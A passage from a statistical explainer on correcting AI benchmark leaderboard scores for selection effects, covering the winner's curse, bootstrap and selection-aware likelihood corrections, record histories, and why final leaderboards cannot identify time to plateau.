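The assumption that systems are equal and independent fits an actual leaderboard poorly, so Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation from task-by-task results. They use a form of the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by drawing repeatedly from the existing data.

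Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues from 12 code repositories. Their snapshot, with a leaderboard dated 27 February 2026, has 173 systems, each a language model together with any agent software around it. Two of them share first place at 79.2%. The results form a grid with a row for each issue, a column for each system, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for success or failure. The method, called the m-out-of-N bootstrap, has four steps:

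1. Draw m rows at random from the N rows in the grid, putting each row back before the next draw. Here N is 500 and m is 268, which is N to the power 0.9, rounded down.
2. Score and rank all the systems on the drawn rows.
3. Take the system that comes first, and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn rows.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply the average by √(m/N).

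The same steps work for any position k in the ranking. As a formula, the adjustment is

b(k) = √(m/N) × (1/B) × Σ [score on drawn rows − score on full benchmark],

where B is the number of repetitions, the sum runs over them, and both scores belong to the system that ranked k-th in that repetition.

Each repetition treats scores on the full benchmark as the true scores and the drawn rows as a smaller benchmark. The analyst can therefore observe the winner's curse directly, which is impossible on the real benchmark because the true scores are unknown. Drawing whole rows preserves the tendency of different systems to fail on the same issues. Since 268 rows give noisier scores than 500, the last step scales the result down, here multiplying it by about 0.73.

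An ordinary bootstrap would draw the full 500 rows, but it would underestimate the inflation because the gaps between the leading systems' scores are partly luck. If two systems have the same true ability but one scores a point higher, the ordinary bootstrap treats that point as a real advantage and gives the other system too few wins. Drawing a smaller number of rows, m, makes the noise larger relative to the gap, so near-ties behave more like ties. If m is too small, however, real differences disappear as well. In the two-model example with a 10-point gap, there is almost no inflation to correct, yet the method subtracts 0.18 points with the authors' usual choice of m and 0.82 points with a much smaller one.

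On SWE-bench Verified, noise inflates the first-place score by an estimated 1.12 points. Two systems tie for first, so Xu and colleagues average their adjustments, which lowers both scores by 0.90 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. The formula for 173 equal and independent systems would give an inflation of 4.9 points. The first-place estimate depends somewhat on m, falling from 1.91 points with 12 rows to 1.12 with 268, the range Xu and colleagues tried, so their published correction is at the cautious end.

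SWE-bench Verified is only a statistical example here. An OpenAI audit in February 2026 found tests that reject correct solutions, and in September Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark flawed. The bootstrap cannot detect such faults because it treats every recorded pass and fail as correct.

### New records and other benchmarks

The repetitions also show that the order could easily have been different. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-place system in 26.4%. Using ranges that cover 80% of each system's simulated ranks, Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in a leading group whose order the benchmark cannot determine. With 99% ranges, the group grows to 29.

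The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, which is four issues out of 500. Seven of the 13 rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points, so one new record of less than a point is weak evidence that the underlying frontier has moved. The comparison does not establish that more than half of the records were luck, because the 0.9 points is an estimate for the leaders of February 2026, not for each record-holder in 2025. Also, the previous record-holder had probably been lucky too, and a rise is wrong only by the difference between the two scores' inflation.

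Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them. The table shows eight of the 14.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 points |
| tau2-bench Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 |
| tau2-bench Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 |
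| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 0.53 |
| tau2-bench Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 |

The number of tasks matters more here than the number of systems. The two benchmarks with the most inflation have 50 tasks each, even though one of them has only seven systems. Retail and Telecom have the same numbers of tasks and systems, but the top Telecom system scores near 100% and well ahead of its rivals, so picking the highest score there adds little inflation.

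Adding tasks to a benchmark reduces the inflation, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. The authors estimate that a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the inflation to half a point, and about 63,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point.

### How well the correction works

Xu and colleagues tested the method by splitting each benchmark's tasks into random halves, 200 times over. They used one half to pick the winner and calculate the correction, and the other half to score that winner afresh. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. (Both figures are larger than they would be for whole benchmarks, because halving the tasks raises the inflation by a factor of about 1.4.)

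The average includes some poor results on the smallest benchmarks, where a good correction would be most useful. On LiveBench instruction following, the winner's score was 7.8 points too high before the correction and 3.2 points too high after it. On tau2-bench Airline, the correction overshot by 1.6 points.

In another test, the researchers generated 100 artificial benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, for which they knew every system's true ability. The correction reduced the winner's average excess from 1.41 points to 0.21, but it reduced the typical error on a single benchmark (the square root of the average squared error) only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because it does not account for whether a particular winner was luckier than usual. A corrected score of 78.3% should therefore be treated as uncertain by a point or two in either direction.

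On the same artificial benchmarks, the ordinary bootstrap left an average excess of 0.46 points. Repeated splitting left only 0.06, but its typical error, 1.64 points, was slightly larger than that of the m-out-of-N method.

A Bayesian correction did worst, leaving 1.10 points. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* presents a fairly simple Bayesian solution, which is to choose a prior for the true values and use it to pull extreme estimates back. How well this works depends on the prior. Xu and colleagues fitted theirs to all 173 systems, including weak ones, and ignored the correlations between them. A score of 79% does not look extreme under a prior that covers such a wide range of abilities, so the correction probably pulled the leaders back too little. The poor result is therefore evidence more against this prior than against Bayesian estimation.

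The method also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from some larger population. The issues in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 repositories, and issues from the same repository may favour the same systems. Allowing for this raised the estimate only slightly, from 1.12 points to 1.16. On tau2-bench Telecom, grouping the tasks into their three categories raised it from 0.18 points to 1.05. Three groups are too few for a reliable estimate, but the increase suggests that treating the tasks as independent may understate the inflation.

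### Picking the best prompt for one model

A developer who tries many prompts with one model and reports the best result faces the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied it with 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. They searched for good prompts with two automatic tuning methods, random search and a tool called DSPy, under four computing budgets. They then tested each resulting shortlist of prompts on separate questions. The naive report is the highest score in that test.

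Their alternative, SIREN, splits the questions into two halves ten separate times. In each split, it uses the scores on one half to weight the prompts, giving better prompts more weight. It then uses those weights to average the prompts' scores on the other half. The final figure is the mean over the ten splits. Within a split, SIREN never uses the same question both to weight a prompt and to score it.

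The naive scores were on average 1.01 to 3.06 points above a common reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. SIREN's average errors against the same reference lay between −0.20 and +0.08 points. Much of this difference comes from the choice of reference, which is the long-run value of SIREN's own weighted average, so the comparison can make the winner's curse look more severe and SIREN's correction more complete than they are.

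That average gives the prompts almost equal weights. Each weight is proportional to e raised to the prompt's score, with the score written as a fraction. Two prompts that score 30% and 40% would get weights of about 48% and 52%, and their weighted average would be about 35%. A developer who used the better prompt could expect 40%, and reporting 40% would not be an error.

Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with performance on fresh data under that method's own rule for choosing prompts. In this comparison, the naive report was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24. Both were right about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases. So luck in the final choice probably added little in these experiments, and the gaps of one to three points should not be read as estimates of the winner's curse.

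### Systems that never reach the table

A corrected top score, like the earlier rerun of system A, can still be lower than the highest true ability among the listed systems. In the two-model example with abilities of 50.0% and 50.5%, the weaker model often wins, so the winner's true ability averages 50.28%. Even a perfect correction would therefore put the frontier about 0.2 points too low on average.

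Unsubmitted systems cause larger errors. The bootstrap works on a fixed pool, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that selective reporting can add biases beyond the one they estimate. Suppose ten developers each test ten equally good variants on a public set of 500 questions and submit only their best, much as companies have done with private testing on LMArena. The real pool then has 100 candidates. If their errors are independent, the top score is about 4.5 points too high, but a bootstrap on the ten submitted variants would account for only about 2.8 of those points.

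The correction can make a frontier estimate worse when the missing system is stronger than all the listed ones. In the earlier example with five systems, lowering the published 81% towards system A's true ability of 78% would move the estimate further from the 86% of system D, which its developer kept private. The grid of passes and fails has no column for a system like D, so any allowance for it has to come from assumptions about which results developers publish.

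## Writing a likelihood that includes the selection rule

An analyst can allow for unpublished results by using a *selection-aware likelihood*, which includes the probability that a result is published, given its score. A *naive likelihood* omits this probability and treats published scores as a random sample of all scores.

The right likelihood depends on how the results were selected and recorded. Developers may publish results one at a time, only when the scores are good enough, or a leaderboard may show only the highest few. Some histories keep only the results that set a new record, and others consist of repeated snapshots.

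### Scores that had to clear a bar

Let f(x | θ) be the probability density of a score x in the candidate pool, where θ is the unknown quantity, here the pool's average score. Let p(x) be the probability that a developer publishes a score of x. Published scores near x then occur in proportion to f(x | θ) p(x). Since readers see only published scores, we divide by the overall probability of publication:

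L(θ) = f(x | θ) p(x) / E[p(X) | θ]

The denominator is the average of p over all the scores X that the pool would produce if θ were its true average. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, call the whole ratio the truncated likelihood and apply it to published research in economics, psychology and medicine. For several independent results, the joint likelihood is the product of their ratios.

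The p(x) in the numerator is the same for every θ, so the whole correction comes from the denominator. Suppose the pool's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, and developers publish every score above 60 and no others. One developer reports 62. The naive likelihood is the same for pool averages of 60 and 64, because 62 is 2 points from each. But developers would publish 79% of the results from a pool averaging 64, and only 50% from a pool averaging 60. Dividing by these shares makes the likelihood of 60 about 1.6 times that of 64.

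Now suppose there are many published scores and their mean is 64. The naive estimate of the pool's average is also 64. The selection-aware estimate is the average that would give a mean of 64 after the scores below 60 have gone. For normal scores, the mean above the bar is

θ + 5 × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), with a = (60 − θ)/5,

where φ and Φ are the height of the standard bell curve and the area to its left, as before. At θ = 60 the second term is about 4.0, so the estimate is about 60.

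The correction is not a fixed discount. It grows quickly as the published scores crowd towards the bar:

| Mean of published scores | Naive estimate | Selection-aware estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 65 | 62.4 |
| 64 | 64 | 60.0 |
| 63 | 63 | 56.7 |
| 62 | 62 | 51.1 |
| 61 | 61 | 36.9 |

Scores packed just above 60 look like the extreme tail of a pool centred far lower. The arithmetic in the last row is right, but the estimate is not credible because it relies on the bell curve being accurate almost five standard deviations from its centre.

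The correction also makes the estimate less precise. With 20 published scores averaging 64, the standard error is 1.1 points for the naive estimate and about 1.9 for the selection-aware one. The selection-aware estimate depends on the publication threshold the analyst assumes. A threshold of 58 would give an estimate of 62.3, and one of 62 would give 53.1, although a single published score of 61 would rule out a threshold of 62.

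Selection is rarely all or nothing. In an example from Andrews and Kasy, a journal publishes every statistically significant result and one in ten of the others. The published estimates are then too large on average. The usual 95% intervals contain the true effect less than 95% of the time when it is small, and somewhat more than 95% of the time when it is moderately large. Whether coverage is too low or too high therefore depends on the true effect, which is unknown.

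### Results that exist but have no public score

Sometimes outsiders know that a system was tested but not how it scored. Statisticians call such a result *censored*. A result is truncated, by contrast, if outsiders do not even know that it exists. Each published result now contributes f(x | θ) p(x), without the division, and each hidden one contributes the probability of staying hidden:

1 − E[p(X) | θ]

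Knowing how many results are hidden can improve the estimate a lot. Suppose we learn that, in addition to the 20 published scores with a mean of 64, developers tested 20 other systems and did not publish the scores. The standard error falls from 1.9 points to 0.9. The estimate stays at about 60, because a pool averaging 60 should have half its results above the bar. If there were 80 hidden systems instead, the estimate would fall to about 56.

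Rows without scores in a rebuilt benchmark history can be useful, but only if the analyst knows why each score is missing. For example, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. If the likelihood assumes that developers hide only low scores, the missing score will count as evidence that the system did badly and will lower the estimate of the frontier, even though the system was probably among the strongest in existence. It is safer to leave such a system out of the likelihood, or to give withholding for safety its own probability that can rise with ability.

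An analyst who doubts the count of hidden results can still use the truncated likelihood. Andrews and Kasy point out that it remains valid when more information exists, because it leaves that information unused.

### Lists of the k highest scores

On many leaderboards, whether a system appears depends on how the others scored. A score of 67 can make a top-three list one month and miss it the next because other systems scored higher. García Rasines and Young stress the difference between rules that keep or drop each observation separately, as in Fisher's albinism problem, and rules that depend on the data as a whole. Rules that depend on the whole dataset make the selected observations dependent on each other, so the likelihood is no longer a product of separate terms for each row.

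Suppose n candidates have independent scores from the same distribution, and the leaderboard shows the k highest, y_1 down to y_k. The likelihood of the list is

L(θ) = [n! / (n − k)!] × f(y_1 | θ) × … × f(y_k | θ) × F(y_k | θ)^(n−k)

Here F(y | θ) is the probability that one candidate scores at most y, and is unrelated to the frontier F(t) of the first section. The leading fraction equals n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1), the number of ways n candidates can fill k ranked places. The factors f are the probability densities of the k visible scores. The last factor is the probability that all n − k unlisted candidates scored no higher than the lowest visible score.

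Take the simplest case, in which only the top score is visible. It is 70, and the standard deviation is again 5. Write z for the distance between the top score and the pool's average, in standard deviations. The maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the average that makes the observed score most probable, solves

z = (n − 1) φ(z) / Φ(z).

With 10 candidates, z is 1.42, so the estimated pool average is 70 − 7.1 = 62.9. With 100 candidates, z is 2.37 and the estimate is 58.1. These distances are slightly smaller than the expected maximum in the previous section's table because they match the most probable top score, which is a little below the average top score.

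Longer lists don't help much. If the leaderboard shows 70, 68 and 67, the estimates become 63.5 for 10 candidates and 57.5 for 100, which are even further apart than with a shorter list. The three scores also provide little evidence about which pool size is right, because they are only about twice as likely with 100 candidates as with 10, using the best estimate for each.

The pool size must therefore come from another source, and public submission counts are a poor one. In the submission history that Yang and Chen examined, submitters declared which base model they started from in only 16.2% of cases. Yang and Chen conclude that an organisation's public count does not give even a lower bound on the number of candidates behind a particular submitted model. An analyst can instead put a prior on the pool size n, for example equal weight on 10, 30 and 100, and average the likelihood over it.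 The final interval then reflects the uncertainty about n.

The last factor in the formula also assumes that every unlisted candidate scored no higher than the lowest visible score. With the list of 70, 68 and 67, this assumption would be false if the developer of the system that scored 70 had also tested a variant that scored 69 and kept it private. It would also be false if a developer never submitted a strong system.

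### From the pool's average to the leader and the frontier

Most leaderboard readers want to know how good the leader is, or how good the best candidate is, rather than the average of the pool. Estimating either one uses that average.

Suppose the 5-point spread of scores combines a standard deviation of 4 points in true ability and 3 points of test noise (4² + 3² = 5²). Ability then accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the variance, and we expect 64% of the leader's distance from the pool's average to be real:

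expected ability = θ + 0.64 × (70 − θ)

This gives 67.4 with 10 candidates and 65.7 with 100, compared with the naive figure of 70. For a given pool average, the leader's ability has a standard deviation of 2.4 points around these values, so the choice between 10 and 100 candidates matters, but less than the ordinary uncertainty about one system.

The underlying frontier is higher than the leader's expected ability, because some other candidate may be the best one. The highest true ability would average about 69.1 in a pool of 10 candidates with an average of 62.9, and about 68.2 in a pool of 100 candidates with an average of 58.1. So the estimated frontier changes by less than a point, even though the estimated pool average changes by almost five. A larger pool implies a lower average but also more chances of an exceptional candidate, and the two effects nearly cancel here. This is encouraging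 for estimating the frontier when the spread in ability is known, but in practice it seldom is.

These corrections assume a bell curve, but the bootstrap that Xu and colleagues use does not. It lowers the leading score on SWE-bench Bash-only, a leaderboard with 41 models and 500 tasks, from 76.80% to 75.71%. This 1.1-point correction is much smaller than those in the invented example, partly because a score near 77% on 500 tasks has only about 1.9 points of noise.

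We can also study the leader without modelling the pool. Since the leader had to beat the runner-up, we can use the runner-up's score as the bar in the truncated likelihood. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) gives a simple version. Suppose two systems score 79 and 78, each with a standard error of 2 points, and we ask whether the leader's true ability exceeds 75. A system with an ability of exactly 75 would score at least 79 about 2.3% of the time and at least 78 about 6.7% of the time. The ratio is 34%, meaning that about a third of its scores of 78 or more would be at least 79, so the evidence is weak. If the runner-up had scored 76, the ratio would be 7%, and the claim would pass a test at the 10% level.

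The method is appealing because it doesn't require the pool size. But the lower limit on the leader's ability falls towards minus infinity as the runner-up's score approaches the leader's, and the top scores on AI leaderboards are often close. The method also requires the real runner-up's score, which may not be public. If a developer privately tested a variant that scored 78.5, the public runner-up's 76 is the wrong threshold.

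### Histories that keep only the records

Some benchmark histories list only the results that set a new record. The periods between records are also evidence, which a trend fitted only to the records ignores. If a record stood for three years, the best result in each of those years did not beat it.

Survival analysis, the study of how long things last, has a standard way to handle such partial information. As Rodríguez explains, a unit that has died contributes to the likelihood the probability density at its time of death, and a unit still alive contributes the probability of lasting at least that long. Smith (1988), in *Forecasting Records by Maximum Likelihood*, applies the same method to sports records, using only the best performance of each year. We know that performance exactly if it set a new record, and otherwise we know only that it was no better than the existing record.

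For benchmark scores, where higher is better, the likelihood is

L = ∏ f(r_t − c_t) × ∏ F(r_t − c_t)

The first product runs over years with a new record and the second over all other years. r_t is the record at the end of year t, c_t is the trend in the yearly best, and f and F are the density and cumulative distribution function of a yearly best's deviation from the trend. Using the best result of each year also means that no pool size is needed, but c_t then reflects both gains in ability and growth in the number of entrants.

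Suppose a system sets a record of 70 and no new record follows for four years. The yearly best varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. Under one hypothesis the trend stays at 67, and under the other it starts at 67 and rises by 2 points a year. The probability of four years without a new record is 50% under the first hypothesis and 0.18% under the second, so the absence of new records favours stagnation by a factor of about 280. Fitting a trend only to the record would leave out this evidence.

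The factor of 280 is right only if developers kept running strong systems on the test. Rodríguez states the survival formulas for *non-informative* censoring, which here means that the reason a result is missing is unrelated to how good it would have been. This assumption fails when developers lose interest in an old benchmark, because their best systems go untested. Suppose there is only a 50% chance in each year that anyone ran a strong system on the test. Each blank year then contributes 0.5 + 0.5 × F, and the evidence for stagnation drops from a factor of 280 to about 4. Both calculations use the same scores, so doubt about who was still submitting can remove nearly all of the apparent evidence.

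Handling the blank years well also does not protect a forecast against a change in the trend. *When might we see a marathon world record*, a 2014 article in the statistics magazine Significance, fitted Smith's model to men's marathon results since 1988, with a straight-line trend and three parameters. It predicted that the best annual performance, in the model's censored sense, would pass the two-hour mark between 2030 and 2037, and that the world record might do so a few years earlier. According to *How Low Can The Women's Marathon Record Go?*, a set of slides by Mabe and Smith (2026), Sebastian Sawe had run 1:59:30 in London by August 2026. The article had assumed that conditions would stay the same. The slides mention one change, the introduction of Nike's Vaporfly shoes in 2017, but do not estimate its effect on the men's record.

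Smith's likelihood multiplies together a term for each year, which assumes the years are independent. But AI results are often related, because a developer's new model tends to build on its previous one. *Parametric likelihood inference for record breaking problems* (1993) allows for dependent observations and shifts in their average over time, using simulation to approximate likelihoods that have no simple formula. Its worked example is the Olympic high jump.

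### Repeated snapshots

A series of snapshots includes systems that entered below first place, which a list of records omits. An analyst can use the series to estimate a path over time instead of a separate value for each date.

Sport offers a working example of this too. Mabe and Smith took the fastest women's times at each Chicago Marathon from 1998 onwards and used the ten best from each race in their main analysis. Turned round so that high values are good, their likelihood for one date is

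L_t = exp{−[1 + ξ(y_k − μ_t)/σ]^(−1/ξ)} × ∏ (1/σ) [1 + ξ(y_i − μ_t)/σ]^(−1/ξ − 1)

The product runs over the k listed results y_i. The location μ_t sets the general level of top results at date t, σ sets their spread, and ξ controls the shape of the tail. A negative ξ gives the results an upper limit, which suits a test with a ceiling. σ and ξ stay fixed, while μ_t follows a trend that links the years.

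This likelihood doesn't include the pool size because it is the form that the top-k likelihood approaches when the pool is large. But the pool size still affects μ_t. When ξ is near zero, a tenfold larger pool of equally good candidates raises μ_t by 2.3σ. With a σ of 1.5 points, that is about 3.5 points of apparent progress with no improvement in ability.

The assumed shape of the trend can matter as much as the treatment of selection. Mabe and Smith used earlier races to estimate the probability that the 2024 winning time would be under 130 minutes. A straight-line trend gave about 1%. A trend that could bend in 2016 gave 25%, and moving the bend to 2013 lowered it to 7%.

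Unlike marathon times, which are new in each race, most rows in a monthly leaderboard snapshot are copied from the month before. If a system's score of 78% has a standard error of 2 points and appears in 12 monthly snapshots, the standard error is still 2 points. Treating the 12 appearances as separate measurements would shrink it to 0.6 points.

The remedy is to give each date credit only for what is new. Suppose n_t candidates have been tested since the last snapshot and m_t of them entered the list. Let b_t be the lowest score on the updated list. If scores stay fixed and operators remove nothing, the new snapshot contributes

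L_t = [n_t! / (n_t − m_t)!] × ∏ f(y_i | θ_t) × F(b_t | θ_t)^(n_t − m_t)

The product covers only the m_t new rows, and θ_t is now the average score of the candidates that arrived at date t.

A small example shows how much this can matter. The top three scores are 70, 68 and 67 in January and 72, 70 and 68 in February. There are ten new candidates each month, and the standard deviation is 5.

| | January estimate of θ | February estimate of θ |
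|---|---|---|
| All three February rows counted as new | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| Only the 72 counted as new | 63.5 | 62.0 |

Only one of February's ten new candidates made the list, and the other nine scored below 68, so the best estimate of the ten candidates' average is lower than January's. Counting every row would again suggest instead that new candidates are getting better. The standard errors are about 2.0 points for January and 2.6 for the corrected February estimate, so the two averages could easily be equal, even though the top score rose by 2 points.

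On a platform like Arena, old rows change as new votes come in. The new votes are evidence, but the old ones should not be counted twice. If the rating after 6,000 votes includes the 3,000 behind last month's rating, the analyst should either replace the earlier rating with the later one in the likelihood or keep the earlier rating and add only the votes cast since.

To join the dates, the analyst adds a rule for how far θ can move from one snapshot to the next. Write q(θ_t | θ_(t−1)) for the probability density of each move and π(θ_1) for the prior on the starting value. For snapshots 1 to T, the full likelihood is

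L = ∫ π(θ_1) L_1 × ∏ q(θ_t | θ_(t−1)) L_t dθ_1 … dθ_T

The product runs from date 2 onwards. The integral averages over all possible paths, giving more weight to those that make plausible moves and fit the snapshots well. Statisticians call this a state-space model, and θ_t is its hidden, or *latent*, state.

Suppose the average in the example typically moves up or down by about 1 point a month. January's 63.5 then serves as a rough forecast for February. Weighting that forecast and February's own 62.0 by their precision gives about 62.9, with a standard error of 1.7 instead of 2.6. The extra precision comes from the assumption about monthly moves. If the average had jumped by 8 points in February, that assumption would pull the estimate toward January's figure and away from the true average.

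An analyst who wants T_g can let the latent state be the frontier gap, with candidates' abilities spread below the frontier. It then makes sense to require that the gap is never negative and, if the stated set is all systems that have ever existed, that the frontier never falls. Each plausible path crosses the threshold at some date or never does, and these dates together form the posterior for T_g.

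Individual models specify the parts of this general construction differently. Long estimates T_g with what the paper calls a coupled dynamic model of the frontier gap. Long's paper on testing defines its hypotheses as regions of the latent state.

### When the selection rule drops out

In the simplest case where the naive likelihood gives the right answer, the probability of publication does not depend on the score. If p(x) is 0.3 for every x, the 0.3 cancels from the numerator and denominator of the truncated likelihood. Andrews and Kasy extend this to probabilities that depend on known features of a result. Suppose operators test every model with downloadable weights and no others. Selection then depends on whether the weights are available, not on the score, so an analyst studying open models can ignore it. The same analyst would have no data on closed models.

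Even blind selection matters when estimating a maximum. Suppose 20 published systems are drawn at random from a pool whose true abilities average 60 with a standard deviation of 4. If developers publish half of their systems, the pool has 40 members and the best has an expected ability of about 68.6. If they publish one in twenty, the pool has 400 members and the expected ability of the best rises to about 71.9. The published scores look the same in both cases, so an analyst needs to know the overall publication rate to estimate the frontier of all existing systems, though not to estimate their average.

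Selection on the score also drops out when the distribution of true abilities in the pool is known. Write h(a) for that distribution, where a is one system's true ability. After a score of x appears in public, the posterior is

posterior of a ∝ h(a) × f(x | a) × p(x)

Since p(x) is the same for every a, it cancels when we rescale the posterior to total one. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about medical studies. Because p(x) cancels, the leader's expected ability, 67.4 or 65.7, needed no further correction for coming first. The selection rule affected that calculation only through the estimate of the pool's average. In practice analysts have to estimate h(a) from published results, and that estimate depends on the selection rule.

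García Rasines and Young describe a long-running disagreement over whether inference should account for selection. Many Bayesians hold that once the data are in, it should make no difference that other data might have led to a different analysis or to none. Some recent authors have challenged this position from within the Bayesian framework. Frequentists judge a method by how often it would be right over repeated samples with the true value held fixed, and selection changes which samples count. For leaderboards, a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average over the pool, provided that h(a) is right, while a conditional frequentist interval aims for the stated coverage at every true ability and is wider as a result.

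Neither argument for ignoring selection works if publication depends on ability in a way the score does not capture. If a developer withholds a model because internal tests show it is dangerously capable, the factor is p(x, a), which varies with a and so stays in the posterior.

### Fixing an unknown publication rate

So far we have taken p(x) as given, but on a real leaderboard it is unknown. García Rasines and Young warn that inference with a completely unknown selection function is ill-posed, because too many combinations of ability and selection fit the same data. The analyst therefore needs either information from outside the published scores or an assumption.

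Repeat measurements are one source. Suppose an evaluator reruns every published system on fresh questions. Without selection, a first score of 62 followed by a rerun of 58 should be just as common as 58 followed by 62. If 30 systems show the first pattern and only 3 the second, developers are apparently ten times as likely to publish a 62 as a 58. In symbols, for any two scores a and b,

f(b, a) / f(a, b) = p(b) / p(a),

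where f(a, b) is the density of pairs whose published score is a and whose rerun score is b. Andrews and Kasy used this idea on large replication projects in experimental economics and psychology, and estimated that significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. The method requires that the evaluator rerun and report systems regardless of how the rerun turns out. People who rerun only the scores they distrust, and write only about failures, would bring in a second selection rule.

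When studies have not been rerun, Andrews and Kasy compare precise studies with imprecise ones. If true effects are unrelated to precision, the imprecise results should look like a noisier version of the precise ones, and departures from that pattern reveal selection. Selection can also favour insignificant results. In research on mass deworming and children's weight, studies without a significant effect seemed more likely to be in the collection, although the estimate was so noisy that there may have been no selection.

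Both approaches estimate only the relative probabilities of publication. A ratio of ten to one could mean that developers publish 100% of high scores and 10% of low ones, or 10% and 1%. Distinguishing these cases requires a count of the unpublished results.

Researchers record clinical trials in registries whether or not they publish the results. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (Dan, Nakano and Hoshino, 2026) uses these registries to set the absolute level of publication. Its model contains a curve for how the chance of publication varies between trials, and a soft constraint penalises solutions that imply an overall publication rate very different from the registry's. To estimate the curve, the paper uses a second outside source, the known distribution of outcomes among untreated patients. If the untreated groups in published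 trials are unusually ill, and trials with such groups tend to report larger effects, that is a sign of selection.

Dan and colleagues tested the method on antidepressant trials, where earlier researchers had recovered unpublished results from regulators and companies. All the evidence together gave an effect of 0.248 on a standardised scale, while the published comparisons alone gave 0.31. They removed the 12 recovered comparisons, fitted their model to the other 71 and got 0.22, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.30. This is slightly below 0.248 but closer to it than the published average. When they ran the model on the full set with the registry constraint relaxed, it returned 0.246, so it made almost no correction when little was missing.

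This is one favourable case, and the test is less independent than it sounds because its reference for untreated patients came from the trials' own control groups. The model also has a check that can rule out its use. For self-rated sleep quality, which trials measured on 21 different scales, the link between untreated outcomes and reported effects was too weak, so Dan and colleagues reported no corrected figure.

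For an AI leaderboard, the nearest equivalent to a registry would be the operators' count of the models they have tested, including those that developers withdrew. Arena's operators must have such a count for their platform, and they could publish it without revealing any scores. The count would still omit variants that developers test only on their own machines.

Without a count, an analyst can assume that all results above some cut-off are equally likely to be published, and discard everything below it. Chen and colleagues do this with 326,060 results from medical abstracts. They measure each result in standard errors from zero and keep those beyond 2.1. This is slightly above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, to avoid results that researchers had adjusted to reach significance. They prove that published results above the cut-off have the same distribution as all results above it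 if and only if the publication probability is constant there. That probability need not be 100%. The analyst can then use the truncated likelihood with a known cut-off and learn about the whole population by extrapolating from its upper part.

In one of their examples, a trial on preventing infections reported a result 2.22 standard errors from zero. After the adjustment, the best estimate of the true effect is between 1.39 and 1.49 standard errors. An exact repeat of the trial would have about a one-in-three chance of a significant result in the same direction.

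The assumption fails when someone computes many results and reports only the largest, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a researcher who has 20 results. A developer does this when it tests private variants and submits the best. If 20 variants are equally good, one that scores x is published only if the other 19 score lower, which has probability F(x)^19. That probability is 4% for a score one standard deviation above the average, 65% at two and 97% at three. It becomes nearly constant only beyond three standard deviations, where a pool of 20 would seldom have any scores.

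## What the final leaderboard cannot tell you

With the right selection rule in the likelihood, the final leaderboard alone may be enough for a good estimate of the current frontier gap. It is usually not enough to estimate the time to near-plateau, T_g, because T_g also depends on how fast the gap is closing, and very different speeds can lead to the same final table.

### Two histories with the same ending

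Take a benchmark that is 24 months old, with a ceiling of 100% and a frontier gap of 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Assume that the gap shrinks exponentially,

g(t) = g_0 × e^(−λt),

where g_0 is the gap at launch and λ is the monthly rate of decline. Here are two histories that fit:

| History | Gap at launch | Month 12 | Month 22 | Month 24 | Further time to reach 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
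| Fast | 0.50 | 0.224 | 0.114 | 0.100 | 10.3 months |
| Slow | 0.15 | 0.122 | 0.103 | 0.100 | 41.0 months |

An analyst who has only the month-24 leaderboard cannot tell which of them happened, and many others fit just as well. The remaining time in months is

24 × ln 2 / ln(g_0 / 0.10),

so if the launch gap could have been anything from just above 0.10 up to 1, the remaining time could be anything from 7.2 months upwards.

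Statisticians say that a quantity is *not identified* when different values of it give the same probability to every record the analyst could have seen. More data of the same kind does not help the analyst choose between those values. If the operators added thousands of questions to the final test, the analyst would know the 0.10 more precisely but would still have no reason to prefer 10.3 months to 41.0.

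Bayesian methods do not solve this problem. The two histories have the same likelihood, so an analyst who thought them equally probable before seeing the leaderboard should still think so afterwards. If the prior is spread over all values of λ, the software will return an ordinary-looking interval for T_g, but the prior will mostly determine its width.

*Terminal Symmetry as a Carrier of Asymmetric Process Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar point about processes that build an object step by step. It compares two processes that produce the same object, one in which two of the steps can come in either order and one in which their order is fixed. Any method that guesses the process from the finished object must be wrong at least half the time on one of the two. This is true even if the method guesses at random, because its probabilities of naming each process cannot add up to more than one.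 Examining more copies of the object does not change this limit. The same argument applies to the fast and slow histories.

A single earlier snapshot easily distinguishes the fast history from the slow one if it is old enough. At month 12, the best system's true ability would be 77.6% in the fast history and 87.8% in the slow one. The standard error on a 400-question test is about 2 points, so a 10-point difference is easy to detect. At month 22, the abilities would be 88.6% and 89.7%, a difference smaller than the standard error of a single score.

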